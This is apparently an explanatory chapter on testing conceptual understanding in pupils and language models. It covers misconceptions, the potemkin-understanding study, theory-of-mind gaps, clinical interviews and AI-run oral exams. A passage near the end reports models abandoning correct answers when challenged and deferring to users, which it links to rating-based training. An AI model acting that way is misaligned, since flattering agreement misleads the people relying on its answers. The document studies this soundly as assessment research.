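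Tall and Vinner also asked 41 students, all with good school grades in mathematics, which of several functions were continuous. Everyone correctly accepted *x*², but one reason they gave was that it has only one formula, which is irrelevant to continuity. Twelve students rejected a function that is 0 for negative numbers and *x* for positive ones. Its graph is unbroken, but some objected that it has two formulas or suddenly changes gradient.

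Thirty-five of the 41 students rejected 1/*x* as continuous. Its graph has a gap at zero, but it is formally continuous because the definition considers only points where the function has a value, and 1/*x* has none at zero. It would be harsh to blame the students, because a school textbook that Tall and Vinner quote describes a similar gap as a discontinuity and gives the strict view only in a footnote.

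The continuity questions did not ask for a definition, so they can't show whether these students knew one. A questionnaire about limits did ask. Of 70 students, only four gave a correct formal definition, and three of those four used it to explain an example. Two years later, Tall and Vinner asked 22 of the students whether the following theorem was true:

If *f*(*x*) approaches *b* as *x* approaches *a*, and *g*(*y*) approaches *c* as *y* approaches *b*, then *g*(*f*(*x*)) approaches *c* as *x* approaches *a*.

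It is false, because *f*(*x*) may equal *b* along the way, and *g*(*b*) may differ from the limit of *g* at *b*. Twenty-one of the 22 said it was true and refused to change their minds, although they had worked with the formal definition for two years. Even someone who understands limits well can easily overlook this exception, but the result still shows how strongly the picture of one quantity moving towards another can override a definition.

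The closest match to Carla comes from a 1989 study by Vinner and Tommy Dreyfus, which Stevens describes in *Concept Image*. In a questionnaire, they asked 271 college students and 36 junior high school teachers in Israel what a function is and whether various graphs and rules could be functions. Under the modern definition, a function assigns exactly one member of a second set to each member of a first set, so it can jump, follow different rules in different places, or have a single exceptional point.

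Some people gave this definition correctly but did not use it to classify the cases. For example, they rejected a function because its graph was broken or changed character partway along. Vinner and Dreyfus called this *compartmentalisation*, keeping two conflicting ideas apart. It was less common among students on more advanced mathematics courses. Ignoring the definition only sometimes led to inconsistent answers, so a concept image can be good enough for many ordinary cases.

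How people learn a concept may explain much of this. Tall and Vinner describe a teacher who gives the general definition of a function, works with it briefly, and then spends a long time on examples that all have formulas. The students can recite the definition but come to think of a function as a formula. Jukić Matić, Kehler-Poljak and Rukavina (2022), in *The Influence of Curriculum on the Concept of Function*, found that the curriculum greatly influenced how trainee teachers in Germany and Croatia defined and imagined functions.

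Conversely, *Students' Understanding of the Function Concept* (Lambertus, 2007) reports that some American college students could define a function although their lessons had never explicitly given them a definition. To find gaps in a learner's concept image, a tester can identify kinds of example that the lessons or textbook leave out and use those in the classification task.

### Examples that students make up

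Making up an example can be hard, even for successful students. Carlson and Oehrtman report that only 7% of students who had earned an A in college algebra could give a function whose output values are all equal. Any constant function would do, such as *y* = 5, which gives 5 for every input. Some students believe that this is not a function, because nothing varies.

When asked for a function whose outputs are all equal, 25% of students with an A in second-semester calculus offered *x* = *y*. In that function each output equals its own input, so the outputs differ from one another. Students in Vinner and Dreyfus's study gave the same wrong answer. Vinner and Dreyfus suggested that many students are unfamiliar with the terms that describe the conceptual side of mathematics, and did not think the answer was a careless slip.

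This makes the failure ambiguous, because a student who misreads "equal to each other" as "equal to the input" may still know that a function can be constant. The tester can ask for a function that gives the same result whatever number goes in. If the student now writes *y* = 5, the wording was the problem, as "how many more" was for Hudson's kindergarten children. The tester can also ask for the outputs when the input is 1, 2 and 3, which gives the student a chance to notice that the outputs are not equal.

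Students can also reject an example that doesn't fit their image of a concept. Four students believed that a sequence can only get closer to its limit and never reach it, so Tall and Vinner showed them a sequence in which every second term equals the limit. The students insisted that it was really two sequences. A tester who only asked them for convergent sequences would probably have received correct ones and missed the false belief.

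### Keystone sets

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) gave language models tasks of this kind in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, named after Potemkin villages, elaborate fronts with nothing behind them. They first argue that a short exam can show that a person understands a concept, even though it can't cover every case, because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will expose the mistake.

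They put this formally, in slightly different symbols from those used here:

1. Let *X* be the set of all statements relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples.
2. An *interpretation* is a function *f* that labels each statement in *X* as valid (1) or invalid (0). Exactly one interpretation, *c*, is correct.
3. Let *H* be the set of interpretations that people can have.
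4. A *keystone set* *S* is a minimal set of statements from *X* such that any *f* in *H* that agrees with *c* on all of *S* must be *c* itself.

Suppose, for example, that people asked for an average speed either understand the concept or use one of three shortcuts: taking the midpoint of the two speeds, taking their harmonic mean or reciting 40. Right answers to items B (equal distances at 40 and 60 km/h) and C (equal times at 30 and 60 km/h) then form a keystone set, because together they rule out all three shortcuts and neither does so alone.

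A model has *potemkin understanding* if it gets everything in a keystone set right but its interpretation is not *c*. Each statement it gets wrong is a *potemkin*. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that exams designed for people are valid tests of models if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. Strictly, it is enough that every misunderstanding a model can have is also one people can have.

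Whether B and C form a keystone set depends on what *H* contains. The learner with two formulas, one for equal distances and one for equal times, gets both B and C right. If even one real person thinks like her, B and C are not a keystone set. A tester can never be sure they have listed every human misunderstanding, so in practice they can only guess that a set is a keystone set.

### The potemkin study

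Mancoridis and colleagues treated a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques (such as the haiku), nine ideas from game theory (such as a zero-sum game) and 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). They marked the 224 definitions themselves and judged 94.2% correct.

They then tested whether the models could use the concepts:

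- **Classifying.** The models said whether given cases were examples. The literary cases included lines from recent poetry competitions, and economics PhD students wrote the game theory ones. For the biases, the models read 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists had labelled each post, and the majority decided.
- **Producing.** The models wrote examples under constraints. For a literary technique, the example might have to be about friendship, contain dialogue and include the word "gravity".
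- **Editing.** The models filled in the missing part of a poem, changed a game so that it did or didn't fit a concept, or added a line to a Reddit post to introduce or remove a bias.

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, and then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

The table shows how often the models were wrong about concepts they had defined correctly. The rows for the three subjects are simple averages of the seven models' rates.

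| Subject | Classifying | Producing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |
| **All 32 concepts** | **27.5%** | **40%** | **40%** |

The published rate for classifying is 0.55, twice the figure in the table. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the share of wrong answers so that guessing, which gets half of yes/no questions wrong, would give a rate of 1. They did not double the rates for producing and editing, so those need no halving.

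Doubling the error rate makes sense if the errors come from guessing. Suppose a model reliably answers a share *k* of the questions correctly and guesses on the rest. Half of its guesses are wrong, so its error rate is (1 − *k*) ÷ 2, and doubling that gives 1 − *k*, the share it guessed on. But if the model follows a wrong rule instead of guessing, and the rule fails on 27.5% of the cases, doubling that to 55% overstates how often the rule fails.

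The subjects differ so much that the overall rates are hard to interpret. The models were good at writing examples of biases but poor at recognising biases in Reddit posts. In game theory, they were much better at classifying games than at producing them. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, misclassified 9% of the games but failed 63% of the production tasks. The overall figure for editing mostly reflects game theory, which supplied 630 of the 791 responses.

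Some of the failures may have little to do with the concept. In one game theory task, a model had to invent a game with a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (ones in which no player can do better without another doing worse), sometimes without using any number twice. Someone who understands the concept could easily miscount the outcomes or repeat a number. Reasonable people can also disagree about whether a post shows catastrophising, so some of the models' errors on the bias labels may be disagreements with two or three psychologists.

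### Models judging their own examples

A learner who gets examples wrong may have a consistent but mistaken idea of the concept, or no settled idea. To tell which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. They then showed each answer to the model that wrote it, in a separate query, and asked whether it was an example of the concept.

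The models contradicted themselves 11% of the time on average (the published score, 0.22, is again double the actual rate). The table compares this with the error rates of the seven models from the main test.

| Model | Contradicted itself | Wrong when classifying | Wrong when producing | Wrong when editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.5% | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
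| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.5% | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.5% | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 6.5% | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.5% | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2% | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |

Of the other two models, both from OpenAI, o1-mini contradicted itself 8% of the time and o3-mini 1.5%. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the models' failures come partly from conflicting ideas of the same concept. That explanation fits GPT-4o, but it fits DeepSeek-R1 poorly, since DeepSeek-R1 almost never contradicted itself and still failed about half of the editing tasks. Either it consistently misunderstood the concepts, or the tasks were difficult for other reasons.

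Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest error rates for producing and editing, yet it contradicted itself far more often than most other models. A contradiction can even be a good sign. If a model writes a bad rhyme and then correctly rejects it, the rejection suggests that it understands what a rhyme is. The self-consistency test can't distinguish this from wrongly rejecting a good rhyme, so someone has to mark the examples independently to find out which step went wrong.

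Another automatic test started from MMLU questions that a model had answered correctly. The model wrote five related questions, answered each one, and graded its own answers. It also wrote slightly wrong answers and graded those, because a model that approved every answer would otherwise get a perfect score. The grades were not what they should have been 31% of the time, which the researchers report as 0.62.

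They call this a lower bound on potemkins because the test would miss any wrong answer that the model believed was right and then approved. The bound holds only if every unexpected grade shows a misunderstanding, but a grade can also be unexpected because the model wrote an ambiguous question or because its deliberately wrong answer turned out to be right. For o3-mini, the rate was 33% in this test but 1.5% in the self-consistency test, so the two tests measure different things.

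### The missing comparison with people

Vinner and Dreyfus found people who could define a function but did not apply the definition. Feynman's students in Brazil could recite Brewster's law but did not connect it with the light on the bay. Mancoridis and colleagues say that potemkins are irreconcilable with how any human would interpret a concept, which assumes that a person who can define a concept can also use it. If some people can define these concepts without being able to use them, then by the formal definition above, a correct definition is not a keystone for those concepts.

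The models still failed, but the objection means that failing to use a concept after defining it is not a mistake peculiar to machines. The study also can't show that models make this mistake more often than people, because the researchers did not give the tasks to people. They reply that people who understand the concepts would not make such mistakes, and they illustrate this with some of the models' failures. But they selected those examples to show mistakes that people typically wouldn't make, so the examples are not evidence about the models' other failures.

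A fair comparison would give the same tasks to people whose definitions had been marked correct by the same standard. Nearly everyone who can define a haiku can probably recognise one, but it is much less clear how many who can define the pseudocertainty effect (treating a conditional outcome as certain) could spot it in a stranger's account of a quarrel.

To answer the objection that one definition is too little to count as a keystone, Mancoridis and colleagues also simulated stricter keystones, which required a correct definition and several correct classifications. They then checked how the models did on ten further questions about the same concept. Stricter keystones improved the results only modestly, which is evidence that a handful of right answers from these models did not guarantee that the next ones would be right.

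The simulation is less decisive than it seems. If a model has to get all ten questions right, one that answers 95% of questions correctly will pass only about 60% of the time (0.95<sup>10</sup>), and one that answers 72.5% correctly will pass about 4% of the time. The simulation also includes no people, so it can't show that a person who passed the longer test would understand the concept. Despite all these objections, the study still shows that, for the models it tested, a good definition was weak evidence that the model could use the concept.

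### Newer models and mental states

All of those models are now old. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that if a claim about what a model can do doesn't explain how the testers got it to perform, the claim applies only to one test configuration. Models that fail when given only a question often succeed with tools or better instructions. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the potemkin tasks on the strongest models of late 2026, so the error rates above should not be applied to them.

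The closest evidence on somewhat newer models is indirect. *PolyReal* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on polymer science. On a 0-to-1 scale combining completeness and correctness, GPT-5 scored 0.61 for explaining how experiments work but 0.37 for identifying hazards in photographs of laboratories. The researchers see a gap between scientific knowledge and its practical use. But the models did not have to define a concept and then apply it, and they may have struggled to see what was in the cluttered photographs.

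*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, October 2026) is a closer match, though it used small models. It examined *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel and how this affects what they do. One of its tests, SimpleToM, consists of very short stories in which a character lacks important information. For instance, a shopper might pick up a sealed tub of yoghurt that has gone mouldy. The model has to say whether she knows about the mould, predict what she will do next, and judge whether her behaviour is reasonable. Each question has two possible answers.

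The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model.

| Question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| What does the character know? | 99.4% |
| What will the character do? | 28.9% |
| Was that reasonable? | 26.2% |
| **All questions** | **51.5%** |

The model was almost perfect on one question and far worse than guessing on the other two, although its total looks like the result of guessing. Guessing would give about 50% on each question. To score 28.9%, the model must have favoured the wrong answer, much as BERT did on HANS. It may have predicted what a fully informed shopper would do. Saxena and colleagues found errors of this kind, in which a model relied on information available to it instead of what the character knew. The doubling rule from the potemkin study would not work here, because it would turn an error rate of 71.1% into a rate of 1.42.

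When the researchers reminded the model of the character's mental state, its accuracy at predicting behaviour rose to 63.2%. Adding brief training on related questions raised it to 69.7%. The model could already identify what the character knew, so the reminder gave it little new information. This suggests that the model failed partly because it didn't use what it could already identify, like the people in Gick and Holyoak's experiments who solved the tumour problem only after a hint. But 63.2% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and a reminder that only weakened the model's bias towards the wrong answer would also bring its accuracy close to 50%.

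Help that improved performance on one task could also worsen it on another. When the model saw answered questions from similar stories, its accuracy at predicting behaviour rose to 66.0%, but its accuracy at judging behaviour fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. Saxena and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each kind of question separately, and they warn that an improvement doesn't prove the model already had the necessary knowledge.

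The gap between recognising a mental state and using it also varied between tests. On SimpleToM it was between 21 and 72 percentage points for the three models, but on OpenToM it was never more than 8.5 points. On a third test, which follows how beliefs change over time, Qwen2.5-7B did better on the applied questions than on the recognition questions. The largest of the models has only 20 billion parameters, and the researchers leave open whether the gap exists in the strongest models.

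### Setting and marking the tasks

These studies suggest some precautions for a tester who uses example tasks:

1. Ask for examples before asking for the definition. Stating the definition may remind learners to use it, which makes them look better than they would be without a prompt.
2. Set the production task before the classification task, so that learners can't copy the cases they have just seen.
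3. Mark the concept and the extra conditions separately. A trip that averages 45 km/h but covers 90 kilometres instead of 180 breaks a condition and still shows a grasp of the concept.
4. Ask for a second example that differs from the first in more than its numbers. For average speed, it could have three parts instead of two.
5. Later, mix the learner's own examples with other cases and ask the learner to classify them all. Have somebody else mark the examples too.
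6. If the conclusion depends on a comparison with people, give the same tasks to people who have already stated the definition correctly.

Suppose Carla is asked for a 180-kilometre trip that averages 45 km/h, and she offers 90 kilometres at 30 km/h and 90 at 60. The next day, the tester mixes her trip with several others and asks which of them average 45, and she includes her own. The tester then reminds her of the rule she stated. She works out that her trip takes three hours plus an hour and a half, so it averages 40, and she changes the distances to 60 and 120 kilometres without further help. A pupil who had only memorised the rule would be unlikely to manage that, so Carla's wrong answers of 45 probably come from habit.

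## Following up in an interview or oral examination

The tester who reminded Carla of her rule chose that question because of what she had just done. A fixed test doesn't allow this, because its author chose every question in advance. In an interview, the tester can ask how the learner got an answer, guess the rule behind it, and make up a question to check the guess.

### Benny

*Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes Benny, a twelve-year-old American who had studied mathematics since second grade through Individually Prescribed Instruction (IPI). Pupils worked through printed exercises alone and had to score at least 80% on a test to pass each skill. Benny was among those who had completed the most units, and his teacher thought he was one of her best pupils.

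Erlwanger asked Benny to write 2/10 as a decimal, and Benny said 1.2. He wrote 5/10 as 1.5. His rule was to add the top and bottom numbers and put in a decimal point, so 400/400 became 8.00. Erlwanger then asked about 4/11 and 11/4. Benny gave 1.5 for both and said that turning the fraction upside down made no difference.

Benny, a student Erlwanger interviewed, said that 0.3 + 0.4 was 0.07. When Erlwanger asked how he had placed the decimal point, Benny said the question had two decimals, so the answer needed two digits after the point. The same rule works for multiplication, where he correctly gave 0.35 for 0.7 × 0.5, so a worksheet on multiplying decimals would not have revealed the problem.

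Benny could do many of the exercises by following a pattern. In one set, pupils wrote numbers such as 6 24/100 as decimals, which takes little more than copying the digits. If he scored below 80%, he looked for a pattern in the correct answers and changed his own to fit. An aide marked the work from a key that listed only one form of each answer, so an equivalent fraction could lose the mark. Benny concluded that his other rejected answers were also right, "no matter what the key says". His teacher saw his mistakes only if he brought them to her. With a pass mark of 80%, a pupil like Benny can also miss every probe and still pass if only one question in five is a probe.

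Erlwanger visited twice a week for eight weeks, first to explore Benny's ideas and then to teach him. Five weeks later, Benny correctly wrote 29/10 as 2.9, but he still said that 0.3 + 0.4 was 0.07. He gave 0.7 for 3/10 + 4/10, and when Erlwanger pointed out the two answers, Benny saw no conflict because only one of the questions used decimals. He did see a conflict when they used a tape measure. He knew that his height and a friend's, 157.5 cm and 145.5 cm, added up to 303.0 cm, but his rule gave 30.30, and he wanted to know why.

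The boy's case shows that a pupil can do well for years on tests of this kind while using rules that a few follow-up questions would expose, though one case can't show how common this was.

### The clinical interview

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget adapted this way of questioning, usually called the *clinical interview*, from psychiatry. In *The Child's Conception of the World*, Piaget (1929) objects that a fixed question can put an idea into a child's head. "What makes the sun move?" suggests an outside cause, so a child who thinks the sun moves by itself may invent one. Asking in turn whether a fish, a bird, the sun and the wind are alive encourages the child to keep saying yes.

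Follow-up questions can also show what a child means when an answer sounds reasonable. Piaget dropped a stone into a glass of water and asked why the water rose. All the children under nine said that the stone was heavy. Further questions showed that they were thinking only about the stone's weight, not its volume.

*The Years 2 through 11* (Ginsburg and Opper, 1988) explains that Piaget later relied less on talk and gave children objects to handle. He also introduced *counter-suggestions*, which contradict the child's view. A child who has mastered the concept should resist them, while one who hasn't is more likely to give way.

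A tester can put these methods together as follows:

1. **Thinking aloud.** Ask the learner to say what she is doing as she works.
2. **Neutral prompts.** Ask "How did you do that?" after right and wrong answers alike, and don't correct her. Ginsburg, in *Math Thinking Conversations*, warns that even a scowl can discourage a child from saying what she thinks.
3. **A new case.** Guess what rule she is using, and give her a probe for it.
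4. **A counter-suggestion.** Offer a different answer, preferably as another pupil's. Zazkis and Hazzan, in *Interviewing in Mathematics Education Research*, note that judging somebody else's solution gives learners some distance from their own performance. It also spares them from having to contradict the interviewer.
5. **A return to the first question.** Talk about something else first. Piaget found that beliefs an interviewer had suggested tended not to last.

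The table shows a short interview with Dana, the learner with two formulas, who would get items A, B and C right on a fixed test.

| Step | The tester asks | Dana replies |
|---|---|---|
| First question | A car travels 60 km at 30 km/h and another 60 km at 60 km/h. What is its average speed? Tell me what you're doing as you go. | Two times 30 times 60 is 3,600. Divide by 90. It's 40. |
| Neutral prompt | How did you decide to do that? | The distances are the same. If the times are the same, you go halfway instead. |
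| New case | What if it travels 30 km at 30 km/h and then 120 km at 60 km/h? | Neither is the same, so I don't know which one to use. |
| Neutral prompt | What can you work out about that trip? | One hour, then two hours. That's 150 km in three hours. So 50? |
| Counter-suggestion | Another pupil said 45, because it's halfway. What would you tell her? | No, it's going fast for longer, so it has to be more than 45. |
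| Return | Can you do the first trip another way? | It's 120 km in three hours. Still 40. |

Dana's second reply reveals her shortcut, and the new case confirms it. She then finds the general method, but the tester had asked what she could work out, which may have nudged her towards it. The tester should record separately what she did before and after that prompt, and give her another trip on a different day. The tester should also challenge some right answers, because otherwise the learner will soon notice that a challenge means she has made a mistake.

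Piaget thought that an interviewer needed at least a year of daily practice with the method, because beginners either suggest the answers they hope for or don't know what to look for. He also warned against treating everything a child says as a considered belief, since some answers are guesses, jokes or attempts to please. Many psychologists have avoided the method because it isn't standardised. Ginsburg and Opper think they are wrong to avoid it, but the lack of standardisation does make results from different interviewers hard to compare.

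### Oral examinations

Oral examinations are graded, so different examiners need to reach similar results. *Structured viva validity, reliability, and acceptability as an assessment tool* (Abuzied and Nabag, 2023) reviews 24 studies of structured oral examinations in medicine and related subjects. In one study from 1989, reliability was 0.7 to 0.8 with a structured rating procedure and 0.3 to 0.4 without it, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

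*Structured approaches to improving outcomes of oral exam* (Torab-Miandoab, Ghafourifard and colleagues, 2026), a larger review of 102 studies, found that structuring an examination did not guarantee that examiners agreed. Correlations between examiners in structured examinations ranged from 0.47 to 0.82. Variation between examiners was a challenge in two thirds of the studies, and student anxiety in 41%.

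Examiners who must read out a fixed list of questions can't follow up an odd answer like Benny's, and following up is the reason for holding an interview. A reasonable compromise is to fix the opening questions and the marking guide but let examiners choose their follow-ups. Abuzied and Nabag also treat a correlation of about 0.5 between oral and multiple-choice scores as evidence of validity. That is somewhat reassuring, but an oral examination whose scores matched the written test's perfectly would give examiners no new information.

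An oral examination may also test how well students speak the language as well as what they understand. *Oral exams in introductory statistics class with non-native English speakers* (Yanchenko, 2024) describes a 15-minute examination in English for nine students in Japan. The four who rated their spoken English as weak averaged 9.5 out of 12, and the other five averaged 10.2. Yanchenko concludes that the examination tested statistics rather than English, but nine students are too few to rule out a language effect. Seven of them also said that their English had made it harder to share what they knew.

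One exchange in that examination shows why follow-ups are useful. Yanchenko asked what "extreme" means in the definition of a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no effect. A student sensibly said it meant far from the likely results. When asked how to know where to draw the distribution of likely results, the student said to calculate it from the sample. The distribution should come from the assumption of no effect, so the first answer had hidden a serious misunderstanding.

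### Examinations run by voice agents

Oral examinations are becoming more common because students can now get an AI to write their coursework. Fortune (2026) reported that some American colleges were returning to them. *Interactive orals*, in which a student might talk to an assessor playing a client, date from 2015. Times Higher Education reports that more than 30 universities have used them.

At New York University's Stern School of Business, Panos Ipeirotis noticed that students who had submitted thoughtful work often couldn't explain a single decision in it. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes the final examination that he and Rizakos built in response. A voice agent questioned students at home about their own project and then about a case from the course. It examined 36 students in autumn 2025, for 22 minutes on average,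 and 37 in spring 2026, for 30 minutes. Three language models graded each transcript separately, then read one another's assessments and revised their own.

Grading cost about $0.29 per student in the first group and $0.96 in the second, and a $99 monthly subscription covered the voice agent. A 30-minute examination would cost about $3.40 without spare minutes on a subscription. Ipeirotis and Rizakos estimate that two human graders would have cost $750 for a class of 36, or about $21 per student. The Decoder reported a cost of 42 cents per student for the first group, but that included only about $5 in total for the voice agent.

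The table shows how students responded to surveys before they received their grades.

| Response | Autumn 2025 (30 students) | Spring 2026 (32 students) |
|---|---|---|
| It tested my actual understanding | 70% | 66% |
| The questions were clear | 33% | 78% |
| It was a fair evaluator | 33% | 56% |
| It was more stressful than a written examination | 83% | 63% |
| I would prefer a written examination | 57% | 53% |
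| I would prefer an oral examination by AI | 13% | 25% |

Some of the agent's early problems would also weaken an interview by a person. In the first group, 31% of the agent's questioning turns contained two or more separate questions. A program that checked for this reduced the figure to 11%. When students asked the agent to repeat a question, it often reworded the question and changed its meaning. It also interrupted students while they were thinking to ask whether they were still there. Students found the agent's voice, which was cloned from a professor's conference speech, aggressive, so the researchers replaced it.

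The agent also couldn't choose at random. The researchers told it to pick one of eight cases, and it chose the same one in six of seven examinations. After they removed that case, it favored another, choosing it in 14 of the next 22. A student could have guessed which case to prepare. The researchers now use a program to make the random choice.

The three graders agreed exactly on 29% of the individual scores in the first group before reading one another's assessments, and on 74% afterwards. The first figure is better evidence of reliability, because graders who see each other's marks may converge. Ipeirotis and Rizakos acknowledge this risk and say they have not yet compared the grades with those of experts marking blind.

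They also argue that a rehearsed answer would fail after one or two follow-up questions, but they didn't test this by examining students who hadn't done the work. Students at home could also have had another AI feeding them answers through an earpiece. Nerves or speaking a second language may cause a poor performance even if a student understands the work. The International Center for Academic Integrity advises that a gap between written and spoken work is meaningful only if it is substantial and systematic.

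### Interviewing a language model

A person or another model can interview a language model in the same way, basing each question on the last reply. The tester can also copy the conversation and continue each copy differently, which is impossible with a pupil, who may learn something from every question. After the model answers 40 to item A, the tester can give one copy a neutral prompt, another a counter-suggestion and a third a new trip, and none of these will affect the other copies.

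When the tester returns to the first question, they should ask it at least once in a new conversation. In the same conversation, the model may just repeat its earlier answer, because that answer is part of the text it is responding to.

A model's response to a counter-suggestion is harder to interpret than a child's. In 2023, Philippe Laban and colleagues gave ten language models classification questions and then challenged their answers, for example by asking "Are you sure?" On average, the models changed their answers 46% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 17%. These models are now old, so the figures shouldn't be applied to current ones. One likely cause of the changed answers is training on people's ratings. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in the same year that raters sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user over a correct one.

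A model that changes its answer when challenged may therefore be deferring to the user rather than revealing brittle understanding. Suppose it changes its answer to item A from 40 to 45 after a challenge. The tester can then ask for the average speed over equal distances at 20 and 80 km/h. If the model answers 32, it still has a correct method for such trips and was only deferring when it changed its answer. If it answers 50, the challenge may have changed its method, or it may be using the midpoint because the user seems to want it. The tester should also challenge wrong answers, because a model that abandons right and wrong answers equally often is responding to the challenge rather than to the mathematics.

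Interviewers can lead a learner without noticing, much as the people who questioned Hans did. Asking "Doesn't the slow part take longer?" gives away the main step in item A. Interviewers can also read too much into a fluent reply. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA mostly turned people's statements into questions, yet some users felt it understood them.

Experienced teachers can be too generous as well. The instructor at NYU initially gave marks close to those of the most lenient model, then accepted most of the stricter models' deductions after reading the passages they cited. Their arguments may have swayed him in some cases, but Ipeirotis and Rizakos also point out that teachers easily give credit for what they believe a student knows. It is safer if someone other than the interviewer marks the transcript and notes every hint before crediting the answer that follows it.

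If a model is the interviewer, the tester can check it by having it question another model that has secret instructions to use the midpoint rule. If the interviewer reports that the other model has a good grasp of average speed, it is not asking the right questions or is judging the answers too generously.

### When an interview is worth the cost

Two graders would need about 30 hours between them to examine 36 students for 25 minutes each, not counting the time to arrange it. A good fixed test is usually a better use of that time for ranking a large class. An interview is more useful when nobody can explain a learner's wrong answers, when right answers look rehearsed, or when wrongly passing someone would be dangerous. Interviews can also help in designing a test. Zazkis and Hazzan describe researchers who assumed they knew why students had given a wrong answer on a written questionnaire,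 then learned from interviews that the reason was quite different.

Once an interview reveals a shortcut, the tester can write fixed items to check for it in other learners. The table gives such items for Benny's two rules.

| Item | Right answer | Benny's rule gives | Probe for his rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write 3/10 as a decimal | 0.3 | 1.3 | Yes |
| 0.7 × 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 | No |
| 0.3 + 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.07 | Yes |
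| 4 + 1.6 | 5.6 | 2.0 | Yes |

A tester can give these items to a whole class in a few minutes, then interview some of the pupils who gave Benny's answers and some who got everything right. The first group may include pupils who reached those answers by different reasoning, and the second may include someone like Dana. *A research-inspired and computer-guided clinical interview for mathematics assessment* (Ginsburg, Lee and Pappas, 2016) offers a compromise between a class test and an interview, in which a computer guides the interviewer.

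## Scoring the answers and separating brittleness from chance

A pupil answers 40 to item A on Monday and 45 to a rewording of it on Tuesday. The new wording may have misled her, or she may have made a slip that she would sometimes make with the original wording too. To tell which, the tester needs more answers and a way of scoring them that allows for ordinary slips.

Suppose a learner answers each item in several versions. The table gives four ways to summarise the results.

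| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Right answers ÷ all answers | Which versions the learner fails |
| Accuracy drop | Accuracy on the originals − accuracy on the changed versions | Gains and losses that cancel out |
| Consistency | Matching pairs of answers ÷ all pairs of answers to the same item | Answers that are always wrong |
| Every version right | Items right in all versions ÷ all items | Whether the failures are brittleness or slips |

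For paraphrases, "matching" means that the two answers are the same, so the tester can measure consistency without knowing the right answer. For variants with new numbers, the tester has to mark each answer right or wrong and compare the marks. Published definitions of consistency differ and are worth checking before comparing figures. For example, *What Did I Do Wrong?* (Errica, Sanvito and colleagues, 2025) uses "sensitivity" for how much answers change between rewordings of a prompt and "consistency" for how much they vary among items of the same class.

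### Repeating the original wording

The share of items right in every version is a useful measure of robust understanding because a shortcut should fail on at least one version, but it also counts slips as failures. If a learner is right 90% of the time and the slips have nothing to do with the wording, the chance of getting all five versions of an item right is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%. The learner would seem to fail about four items in ten because of the wording, although the wording has no effect. With ten versions the share falls to 35%, so studies that used different numbers of versions aren't comparable on this measure.

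Real learners usually make more of their mistakes on hard items, which raises the share of items with all five answers right above 59%, but accuracy alone doesn't show by how much. The tester can find out by repeating the original wording as many times as there are rewordings. If the learner gets all five repeats right on 59% of items and all five rewordings right on 59%, the wording made no difference, but if the figures are 80% for repeats and 59% for rewordings, it did. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, explains that with only one answer to each item, the tester can't distinguish a learner's particular weakness on that item from bad luck.

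With a language model, each repeat should be a new conversation with the same settings. Some settings make a model pick the most likely continuation every time, so the repeats agree almost perfectly, even on questions where another answer was almost as likely. The settings that people will use in practice are a better choice.

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) applied this control to 25 language models acting as judges of text from other sources. In one task, the judges rated the coherence of 250 summaries from 1 to 5. When the wording of the instructions changed, Llama 3 8B gave the same rating 66.8% of the time, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did so 61.6% of the time. With identical instructions, Llama always gave the same rating, but DeepSeek did so only 67.0% of the time. Rewording therefore accounts for all of Llama's changes, whereas DeepSeek would have changed many of its ratings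 anyway.

Among the judges whose results were steady enough to use, rewording lowered agreement on this task by an average of 18.1 percentage points more than repetition alone did. On three tasks with only two possible answers, it lowered agreement by 3.4 to 5.7 points. Much of the difference comes from the longer scale, which leaves more room for a judge's ratings to vary. When the researchers reduced the ratings to "high" and "low", the 18.1-point drop shrank to 7.4 points.

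Random variation can hide a real effect of wording, so DeepSeek's small gap doesn't show that wording hardly affects it. If rewording changes a judge's probability of saying "yes" from *p* to *q*, and the tester repeats both wordings, agreement between identical prompts exceeds agreement between different wordings by (*p* − *q*)<sup>2</sup> on average. A judge that goes from always answering "no" to always answering "yes" on one item in ten has a gap of 10 points. A judge whose probability of "yes" rises from 50% to 60% on every item has a gap of only 1 point, though both judges say "yes" 10 points more often after the rewording. Bellibatlu and colleagues draw no conclusion about a judge on a task if its repeats agree less than 90% of the time. With enough repeats, a tester can instead compare how often each answer occurs under each wording.

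#### Choosing the right comparison

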